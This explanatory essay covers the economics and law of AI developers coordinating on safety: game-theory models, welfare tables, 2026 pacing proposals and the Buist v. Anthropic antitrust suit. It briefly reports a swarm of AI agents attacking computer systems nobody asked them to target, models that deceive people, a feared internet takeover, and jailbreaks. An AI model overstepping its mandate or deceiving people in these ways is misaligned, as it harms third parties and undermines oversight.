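# Who gains when AI developers coordinate: firms, consumers and the public

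## What coordination between AI developers is, and who can gain from it

AI developers are companies that build and sell advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are among the largest, and sell subscriptions to the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Rival developers coordinate on safety when they act on a shared understanding about it. They might exchange information about their models' weaknesses, commit to the same tests, or slow development together.

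The idea of coordination between AI developers drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers jointly slow AI progress. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that a joint slowdown would make paid subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

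A developer that delays a model on its own initiative is not coordinating, even if its rivals later do the same. US law makes roughly the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on dealings between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show that one exists. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They infer an agreement largely from public statements in which the leaders of the other three companies endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. Whether that amounts to an agreement is for the court to decide.

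### Four forms of coordination

The four forms below differ in what the developers agree about, and they run from the lightest restriction on competition to the heaviest.

**Sharing safety research.** In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in models, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Flaws include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Information about threats covers who is trying to break into or manipulate models and how. Dangerous capabilities include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. By the members' own account, in the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. An agreement like this leaves each company free to decide what it sells, when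 and at what price.

Developers can agree on a **common minimum standard** that every product or company must meet, while continuing to compete above it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) described this kind of cooperation, in which companies keep competing and each takes proper precautions because it expects the others to. A minimum standard can still do harm if incumbents set it at a level newcomers cannot afford to meet. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of writing anticompetitive standards and calling them safety.

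**Joint restraint on releases.** Developers agree on when they will hold a product back. The most developed proposal is by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out its steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate and fix the problem, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers defined beforehand. The scheme covers development as well as release, so it overlaps with the next form of coordination.

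**A slower pace of development.** Developers agree to limit how fast capabilities improve, which restricts research long before there is a product to sell. Amodei proposes such limits together with common standards. He distinguishes this "pacing" from a halt, since companies would keep training models. A developer bound only to hold back releases could keep building stronger models and use them internally, while a limit on pace would cover those models too.

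Under all four forms of coordination, the developers keep separate owners and continue to compete for customers. A merger, by contrast, leaves one owner and one set of prices, and usually ends competition between the companies completely. The US competition agencies drew this distinction in guidelines they issued in 2000, which defined a collaboration between competitors as one or more agreements "other than merger agreements", as quoted in the Energy Antitrust Handbook's *Joint Ventures And Joint Action By Competitors*. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024, and the Justice Department said it would look at collaborations case by case. The four forms differ in how much competition the developers give up. Companies that share research give up almost none. A standard ends competition below the minimum it sets, a restraint on releases ends some of the competition to be first, and a slower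 pace limits competition over how capable the models are, which may be what developers compete on hardest.

Rivals who fix prices agree on what to charge and gain at their customers' expense. Courts treat price fixing as illegal *per se*, meaning that they do not consider justifications for it. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Sharing research and setting standards are very different from price fixing because the companies still set their own prices and quantities. A joint limit on releases is much closer to it. Courts have usually treated agreements to limit output like agreements on price, since scarcity pushes prices up, and Felstead argues that a formal pact to stop developing and releasing models could look like an agreement to limit output. He sees less legal risk if each developer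 contracts separately with an outside auditor who decides when to pause, and little risk in purely voluntary pauses.

The analogy with output is imperfect because a developer can serve one more customer with an existing model at modest cost, so a slowdown need not make subscriptions scarce. It does hold back quality, so customers might pay the same price for a weaker model than they would otherwise have had. That loss will not show up in a price index.

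### Three groups and how to measure their gains

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes the companies that develop AI, the people who use it, and the members of the public affected by its use. Each group's gain needs to be measured separately.

Developers gain from coordination if it raises their after-tax profit over a period of years. Coordination can lower profit by delaying a product, or raise it by sparing the industry a scandal or letting companies spend less on trying to get ahead of each other. The industry's total profit may not show how these effects differ between companies. A joint slowdown, for example, might protect the leading company's position but ruin a company that was about to overtake it.

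Consumer surplus measures how much users gain from a product. It is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. Someone who would pay only $22 has a surplus of $2. The total surplus is the sum across all users, including those on free plans, who pay zero. Suppose a joint slowdown delays an improvement that would have made the chatbot worth $60 to the first user. If the price stays at $20, that user forgoes $10 of surplus for every month of delay. If extra testing makes the chatbot more reliable, the same user might value it at $55, which raises the surplus by $5 a month. Coordination can have both effects at once. Economists have to estimate consumer surplus because sales records don't show what people would have been willing to pay. One method is to ask people how much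 money they would accept to give up a service for a month.

The public's gains are the hardest to measure because they mostly have no price. The largest is usually avoided harm, which economists value by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and a precaution that halves the chance is worth $5 million a year. For rare disasters, nobody knows the probability well, and the estimate can be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. The public also receives tax revenue from developers' profits. Tax moves money between groups without creating any, so including it in both profit and revenue would count it twice. Wider benefits include medical discoveries that reach people who have never used an AI model. If coordination slows development, it postpones these benefits, so the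 public can also lose from it.

One person can belong to all three groups. A nurse may pay for a chatbot, hold Google shares through a pension fund, and work in a hospital that an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down. The lawsuit also involves both consumer and public interests. The plaintiffs are suing as subscribers who want the value they paid for, while their lead attorney told the press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety.

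### Externalities and spillovers: the case of car brakes

A car's brakes protect its buyer as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on such outsiders an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered people both inside and outside the cars.

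A carmaker spends too little on this kind of benefit because it can charge only the buyer. Suppose a better brake adds $100 to the cost of a car, and the extra safety is worth $70 to the buyer and $60 to everyone else on the road. The brake is worth $130 in total, so society would gain from it. But the buyer will pay only $70 more, so the carmaker would lose $30 on every car and keeps the old brake.

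The law can change that calculation. If courts made the carmaker pay for injuries to pedestrians, the better brake would save it $60 a car in expected damages, and it would gain $30 a car overall. A regulation requiring the brake would also lead carmakers to fit it. So would an agreement among all carmakers, since none of them would then lose sales to a cheaper rival. However, if the price of every car rises by the full $100, each buyer pays $100 for something worth $70 to them and is $30 worse off, while other people on the road are $60 better off.

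Buyers may not even pay the $70 if they cannot tell good brakes from bad ones. Askell and colleagues expect this problem to be serious for AI, because customers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, just as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Their example of harm to outsiders is facial recognition. The people a government tracks with it are not the developer's customers, and unless someone can hold the developer liable, safeguards may cost the developer more than they bring in. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology for this reason. Companies also have motives other than profit, and Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case.

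A spillover is a benefit that rivals or outsiders get from one company's work without paying for it. Suppose it would cost $10 million to find out why brakes fail, and the answer would save each of five carmakers $4 million, or $20 million in total. If the other four can copy the answer for free, a carmaker that does the research alone spends $10 million to save $4 million, so none of them will do it alone. If the five split the bill, each pays $2 million and saves $4 million. The AI equivalent is a published safety technique that other companies can adopt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes they will.

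### The total gain and its division

When people argue about coordination, they often confuse whether it increases the total gain to firms, consumers and the public with who gets what. An agreement can increase the total but distribute it badly.

Suppose developers agree to test their models for longer and release them later. In the invented figures below (in billions of dollars a year), developers gain a little because they spend less on racing each other. Users lose because better models reach them later. The expected harm to the public falls by half.

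| | Without the agreement | With the agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' profit | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Users' consumer surplus | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Expected harm to the public | −60 | −30 | +30 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The total rises by $20 billion, but users lose $15 billion as customers. They get some of it back as members of the public, but perhaps not all of it. If there are 100 million users in a population of 300 million, each user loses $150 as a customer and gains $100 as a member of the public, a net loss of $50. Each of the other 200 million people gains $100.

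A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and this agreement fails that test. It passes the weaker test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, under which the winners must gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers. If the government raised $20 billion from the public and paid it to users, users would end up $5 billion ahead, the public $10 billion and developers $5 billion. But the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require anybody to make that payment, and without it the agreement leaves users worse off.

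The division can also change while the total stays the same. If developers used the agreement as cover to charge customers $10 billion more, and no customer stopped buying, profit would be $55 billion and consumer surplus $75 billion, with the total still at $100 billion. In practice, some customers would stop buying, and the total would shrink.

The $30 billion of avoided harm is the least certain number in the table, and whether the total is a gain or a loss depends on it. Developers and users together lose $10 billion, so the agreement increases the total only if it spares the public more than $10 billion of harm. If it spared them $5 billion, the total would fall by $5 billion. Developers would gain $5 billion in either case, so their willingness to sign is not evidence that the agreement is good for everyone else.

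## The view that coordination on safety benefits firms, users and the public

Askell and two colleagues make the fullest case that everyone gains from coordination on safety. In 2019, when all three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, they argued that competition can push AI developers to a level of safety that is too low for the public and lower than they themselves would like. An agreement to be more careful would then help both. OpenAI would have been a party to any such agreement, so the argument is worth checking step by step.

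### Why developers may be less careful than they want to be

Companies usually have three commercial reasons to make a product safe. Buyers pay more for safe products and avoid brands with a bad record, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators can fine them or block a sale. In a well-functioning market where everyone knew how risky each product was, companies would spend about the right amount on safety.

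Askell and colleagues think all three reasons are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a model for safety. They could wait to see which models fail, but everyone would be exposed to those failures in the meantime, and some may be irreversible. Developers also have incomplete information, because neural networks are hard to interpret. A developer can therefore honestly overrate the safety of its own system, and a regulator with the same poor information may be too strict or too lax.

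Liability works when a victim can identify who caused the harm and that company can pay. If AI-written falsehoods weaken people's trust in everything they read online, no single developer is clearly to blame. Future generations cannot sue for harm done to them. Other harms may be too large for any company or insurer to cover. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest.

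Regulation was the weakest of the three in 2019, when hardly any laws dealt specifically with AI. Askell and colleagues expected regulating AI to stay difficult, because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge and companies could move to another country. American states have since passed laws on the most advanced models. But the lead lawmakers behind three of those laws wrote in a September statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on developers to agree on a framework for it immediately.

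Racing weakens these incentives further. Testing takes time, and the first company to release a new kind of system may win customers who find it hard to switch later, or secure scarce engineers and hardware. If one developer cuts its testing by three months to get ahead and its rivals do the same to keep up, they all end up in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut testing, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. At its worst, the race leads developers to cut so much safety work that even winning is barely worthwhile.

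Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. On this account, AI differs from pharmaceuticals mainly in that its institutions are less developed, and better law could achieve much of what an agreement between developers would.

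The argument depends heavily on developers gaining an advantage by going first. Askell and colleagues concede that they may not. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want, and some business research finds that these benefits often outweigh those of being early. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, developers have less reason to cut safety work and less need for an agreement. Askell and colleagues therefore say that their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

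### Why a safety race differs from a price war

A race to cut safety is a collective action problem, in which the developers would all be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. A price war has the same structure. If two developers charge $20 a month and one cuts its price to $15, the other follows, and they end up with the same customers and less money. Both developers would like to agree to stop cutting prices, but their customers would not want them to, since each customer is saving $5 a month.

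Askell and colleagues consider a price war mostly good for consumers, though a company sometimes sells below cost to drive a rival out of the market. They note that antitrust law exists to protect price competition. A race to cut safety gives customers a riskier product and also endangers people who never bought it. Their other example of competition that hurts outsiders is pollution.

The case for voluntary coordination on safety requires that competition leave the public with too little safety and also leave developers worse off than they would be under an agreement. If competition hurts only the developers, they may want to stop competing, but their agreement would be a cartel. If it hurts outsiders but suits the developers, they have no reason to agree, and the government has to step in.

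The cooperation that Askell and colleagues defend amounts to a common minimum standard. A developer might have to delay a product until it was safe, but the authors do not propose a common limit on how fast capabilities improve. The 2026 proposals go further, and their contrast with price wars is less clear because customers may want faster progress, just as they may want lower prices.

### The two-developer game

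Askell and colleagues represent the problem as a game between two developers, each of which can cooperate by being careful or defect by cutting corners. The table uses invented numbers to show one developer's payoff in each case. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | a = 6 | b = 1 |
| Developer cuts corners | c = 8 | d = 3 |

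The developer does not know what its rival will do. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival being careful, then being careful has the higher expected payoff when

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d.

With these numbers, being careful is worth 6p + 1(1−p), or 1 + 5p. Cutting corners is worth 8p + 3(1−p), or 3 + 5p. Cutting corners is always worth 2 more, even if the developer is certain that its rival will be careful. The rival reasons the same way, so both cut corners and get 3, although both would have got 6 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

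Now suppose that courts hold a developer liable when it is less careful than its competitor, and that this lowers *c* from 8 to 5. Cutting corners is then worth 5p + 3(1−p), or 3 + 2p. Being careful is worth 1 + 5p, which is more when *p* is greater than 2/3. A developer will therefore be careful if it is 80% sure that its rival will be, but will cut corners if it is only 50% sure. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both developers are careful and one in which neither is. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other.

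The effect of liability depends heavily on when it applies. If courts also took 3 points from each developer when both cut corners, *d* would fall from 3 to 0. Being careful would then be worth 1 + 5p and cutting corners 5p, so each developer would do better by being careful even if it didn't trust the other.

Five factors make cooperation more likely in this game:

- **High trust** (a higher *p*). Developers can build trust by letting outsiders see how they work. Trust can feed on itself, and so can distrust.
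- **Shared upside** (a higher *a*). Being careful together becomes more valuable, for example because customers pay more for safe products.
- **Low exposure** (a higher *b*). A careful developer loses less if its rival turns out not to be careful.
- **Low advantage** (a lower *c*). Fines, lawsuits and lost customers reduce what a developer gains by cutting corners while its rival is careful.
- **Shared downside** (a lower *d*). Both developers expect to suffer more if neither is careful, perhaps because an accident would bring harsh regulation on the whole industry.

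(A footnote in the paper swaps *b* and *c* when it restates these conditions, apparently by mistake.)

In the version with *c* at 5, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the necessary trust from 2/3 to 1/2, but these changes affect welfare very differently. Raising *a* improves the good outcome, while lowering *d* encourages cooperation only by making the bad outcome worse, so developers who still fail to cooperate are worse off than before.

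Real developers interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the original game, a developer that cuts corners while its rival is careful gains 2 points once, but loses 3 in every later round if the rival stops cooperating in response. Askell and colleagues therefore think the one-round game is probably too pessimistic. They add in a footnote that if AI advances very rapidly, the race may be more like a single round, because there is less time to punish anyone who breaks the agreement. A close race also makes cooperation harder, since a small cut in safety work may be enough to take the lead.

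The game leaves out several things that would matter in practice. Care comes in degrees, a developer can cut corners without realising it, and rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. The two developers may also gain unequally. If cooperation raises their combined profit but ends one developer's chance to take the lead, that developer will refuse unless the other compensates it.

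### Adding users and the public

The payoffs so far belong to the developers. The next table adds invented figures for everyone else, using the original game without liability.

| Outcome | Developers | Users | The public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 + 6 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| One careful, one cuts corners | 1 + 8 | 12 | 2 | 23 |
| Both cut corners | 3 + 3 | 8 | −12 | 2 |

If both developers move from cutting corners to being careful, each gains 3 points, users gain 2 and the public gains 21. This is the result Askell and colleagues have in mind. It is the best joint outcome for the developers, but users do best when only one developer is careful. They then get 12, because they can choose between an early product and a dependable one. This assumes users can tell the two products apart, which Askell and colleagues doubt.

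Under a different assumption, users lose from the agreement instead of gaining. Suppose that hastily built models rarely harm their users and arrive a year earlier. Users might then get 14 when both developers cut corners, and 4 points less under an agreement to be careful. The developers would be just as keen to sign. Their payoffs don't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. If "careful" meant keeping prices high, the developers' payoffs could be exactly the same, and they would be just as keen to agree. Users, however, might get 5 under that agreement and 14 in a price war.

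Developers might also settle on a standard that is too weak. For example, a cheaper version of "careful" might give each developer 7 points, users 9 and the public −2. All three groups do better than when both developers cut corners, but the total is 21, compared with 31 under the stricter standard. The developers would choose the weaker standard because it gives them 14 points together rather than 12, and most of the benefit of the stricter one goes to users and the public, who have no say in the choice.

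The same problem affects how much developers will spend on making an agreement work. Askell and colleagues define the *cooperation surplus* as the extra value that cooperation would create for the companies, and say companies should be willing to invest to capture it. In the table, that surplus is 6 points (12 minus 6), while society gains 29. If an inspection scheme that made cooperation possible cost 10 points, it would be well worth having for society, but the developers would not pay for it without public money or a legal requirement.

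Askell and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities. They say only, in their conclusion, that helping companies to develop AI responsibly has "important positive externalities for consumers and the general public". Their reasons for expecting less harm are good, but the result follows partly from their definition of responsible development, which requires risks to be at a level most people would consider tolerable. An agreement that achieved this would almost inevitably make the public safer. It could still be bad for users if they had to wait too long or pay too much, and the paper has no figures for either.

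### The July 2026 staff statement

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar argument in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement addressed to the US government. It had 1,171 signatures at one count, and more people signed later. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

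The proposal was to give "industry, government, and society at large" the option of buying time to deal with risks and strengthen oversight. It did not call for a slowdown yet. Developers and the public would both benefit from having that option, and users would lose nothing until somebody used it. Until then, the cost is mostly for research into verification and governance, which developers have too little reason to fund on their own.

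Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the underlying difficulty a "giant collective action problem" in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. Axios made the comparison with game theory in a 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explained that the tools matter because companies and countries would need to verify that all the others were keeping to an agreement; in the game, this verification raises *p*.

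Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, but support was far from universal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed with the statement or never seen it. Notebookcheck reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had organised it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies.

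### Amodei's September essay and his rivals' replies

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

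He proposed that each leading developer first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In game-theoretic terms, the evaluators would give rivals a reason to trust one another before they agreed to give anything up.

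Amodei claims that developers would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a smaller gain than Askell and colleagues expect, but it rests on the same reasoning, that no developer loses its place if all of them slow down together. The United States would keep its lead over other countries. The public would be safer and have more time to debate how AI should be used. People would still get the cures and economic growth that Amodei expects from AI, and he thinks progress would still seem fast.

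Amodei thinks the extra time is worth much more now than it would have been in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers can study how that happens. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

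That argument about how time would help is plausible, but we can't work out from it how much the public would gain, because Amodei gives a rough size for the disaster but no probability. If the damage were $300 billion and pacing cut the chance of it from 20% to 10%, the benefit would be $30 billion, but it would be only $3 billion if pacing cut the chance from 2% to 1%. Neither figure includes the even larger harms he expects from more powerful AI.

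Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the endorsements from rival leaders came within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied after an hour that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

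The leaders said very little in these replies about who would benefit. Musk gave no reason in the words Berkowitz quoted. Hassabis referred to "this critical moment", which suggests that he had society's safety in mind. Altman made the only specific commitment, calling evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and saying that OpenAI would have them too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The replies do show that the leaders of competing companies considered a slower race acceptable, or wanted people to think they did.

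Berkowitz suggested that offering to slow down might also benefit developers, because it might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the proposal was an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves.

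In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. If all developers slow down equally and keep their places, the leading company benefits most. This point does not refute Amodei's argument about safety, and it is consistent with his claim that developers would keep their commercial advantage.

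Amodei also accepted that a slowdown has a limit. In a passage Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian ones, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and threaten national security. A Chinese developer outside the agreement is like the rival that cuts corners, and the longer the slowdown lasts, the lower *b* becomes for every developer in the agreement.

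### From agreement to legislation

Private coordination also had a legal problem. Amodei had written that an agreement on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. The subscribers suing the companies quoted both remarks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. A law that binds every developer does not depend on a private agreement in the same way. Amodei published an outline of such a law on 30 November, shortly before the Democrats were due to take control of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

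In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers must test their models and submit to audits.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with the access of an employee.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government and industry pace the most advanced AI development more generally.

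The first three measures deal mainly with the poor information that Askell and colleagues identified in 2019. Regulators, and perhaps buyers, would learn more about the risks, and developers could more easily tell whether their rivals were being careful. The speed limits and the pacing rule would change the payoffs directly, by forbidding the fastest development or making it costly. If enforcement were reliable, a developer could be careful without having to trust its competitors. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily.

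Amodei says the whole industry can become safer through a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies press others to match them. His main example is recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. The public gains from safer models, and from better oversight when developers publish detailed risk analyses.

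This is a claim that a firm loses less by being careful alone than the game assumes, because a good reputation attracts staff and customers. Suppose reputation raised *b* from 1 to 4 in the version with liability, where *c* is 5. Being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and nobody would need an agreement. Amodei evidently doesn't think the effect is that strong, since he calls the race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation as well. His evidence for the Race to the Top is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in believing that the approach works.

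Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic encourages two races at once. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. That acceleration may be acceptable if the leader's safety practices are good enough. Mowshowitz considers them badly inadequate, so he thinks Anthropic is drawing the rest of the industry towards a poor standard while also speeding it up.

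Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about liability, which matters more directly to users. Amodei wants developers to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law, and he wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Users and members of the public could therefore still sue for compensation if the federal standard proved too weak. They could not recover losses from waiting longer for better models, because developers would not be liable for a lawful delay.

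## The view that coordination between rivals harms users

Users who think a slowdown costs them money can sue, arguing that the delay itself is unlawful, as four chatbot subscribers did in September 2026. Their case depends on the old argument that competition forces rivals to keep improving their products to hold on to customers, so customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve more slowly.

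### How a slower pace can work like a price rise

A slowdown holds back improvements, which can harm users as much as a cut in output that makes subscriptions scarce.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $30 a month to them. That value rises by $2 every month with competition, but by only $1 under an agreement to go slower. After a year, the chatbot is worth $54 a month with competition and $42 under the agreement. The price is $20 either way, so the subscriber's surplus is $34 with competition and $22 under the agreement. By then, the agreement is as bad for this subscriber as a price rise of $12 a month. The monthly losses over the year add up to $78, about a third of the $240 that the subscription costs.

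Developers do better when they coordinate. Suppose four companies of equal size each spend $10 billion a year on research and training, and none gains customers because the others always keep up. If only one company cut its budget to $6 billion, it would fall behind and lose subscribers. If all four make the same cut, each keeps its quarter of the market and saves $4 billion a year, without ever discussing prices. The leading company also has less reason to fear that a rival will overtake it.

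Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, explains that developers find it hard to ease off without an agreement because customers can switch chatbots very easily. At the CES trade show in 2025, makers of AI-powered gadgets told him they could easily switch if their chatbot provider raised its prices. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but if he is right, easy switching protects even subscribers who never switch, because their provider has to match its rivals to be sure of keeping them.

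Competition also helps developers find out what users want, including how much safety they want. A developer that discovers a cheap way to make its model more reliable can win customers with it straight away. If all developers follow one timetable, they may have to wait for each other, and a mistake in the timetable affects them all.

The loss to users could be smaller than in the example. Somebody who uses a chatbot to draft emails may gain nothing when it gets better at physics. Developers could use the $4 billion they save to make their models more reliable, which would give users some of their $12 back. If models became more alike, developers might also have to compete harder on price. But users would have no say in any of this, and developers would have less reason to pass on their savings than they do when a rival might release something better next month.

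### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, which leaves out people on free plans, who would also wait longer for better models.

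The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) to slow the rate at which the four companies improve their products. In their account, most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) notes that they also allege the coordination started to take shape months earlier. The plaintiffs quote the July staff statement, whose signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The plaintiffs think customers are entitled to this pressure, which the signatories saw as a danger.

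According to Stan, every factual source in the complaint is an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They present this as a strength, writing that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as the confirmation. Three days after the essay, Lehane said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

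Lehane's statement is probably the most useful of these to the plaintiffs, because it describes contact between competitors and not just agreement with an essay. It does not show whether they discussed speed. It also leaves out SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends more on Musk's public endorsement.

The plaintiffs also argue that the request for an antitrust waiver proves the companies understood the plan as coordination, and that going ahead without a waiver proves intent. The request is weak evidence, since a careful company would ask even about a plan that turned out to be legal. Altman's decision not to wait looks worse, but his words were narrower than the plaintiffs suggest. Huamani quoted him as saying, after a remark about consistent safety requirements, that OpenAI did not need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". A company can do a lot of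 that work without agreeing on a speed limit with anyone.

The plaintiffs claim that subscriptions will be worth less than they would have been with full competition. They want a jury trial, an injunction against the agreement and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove). If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each, a year's loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. A plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one member of an illegal agreement, so even a company with a minor role takes a large risk.

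The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but they do not allege that the developers' safety concerns are fake. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that they support each company's right to slow down independently. They also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. They would have had little chance of stopping those requests anyway, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

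The lawsuit is narrower than the economic argument behind it, because it contests only the developers' right to decide on a slowdown among themselves. If Congress ordered the same slowdown, subscribers would wait just as long for better models and lose just as much, but the plaintiffs would have no antitrust claim.

The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling as of early December 2026. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. If this complaint survives, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages, which would show whether there was an agreement far more clearly than any public statement.

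### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. The subscribers have to prove that the companies had an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained competition, and that it harmed them.

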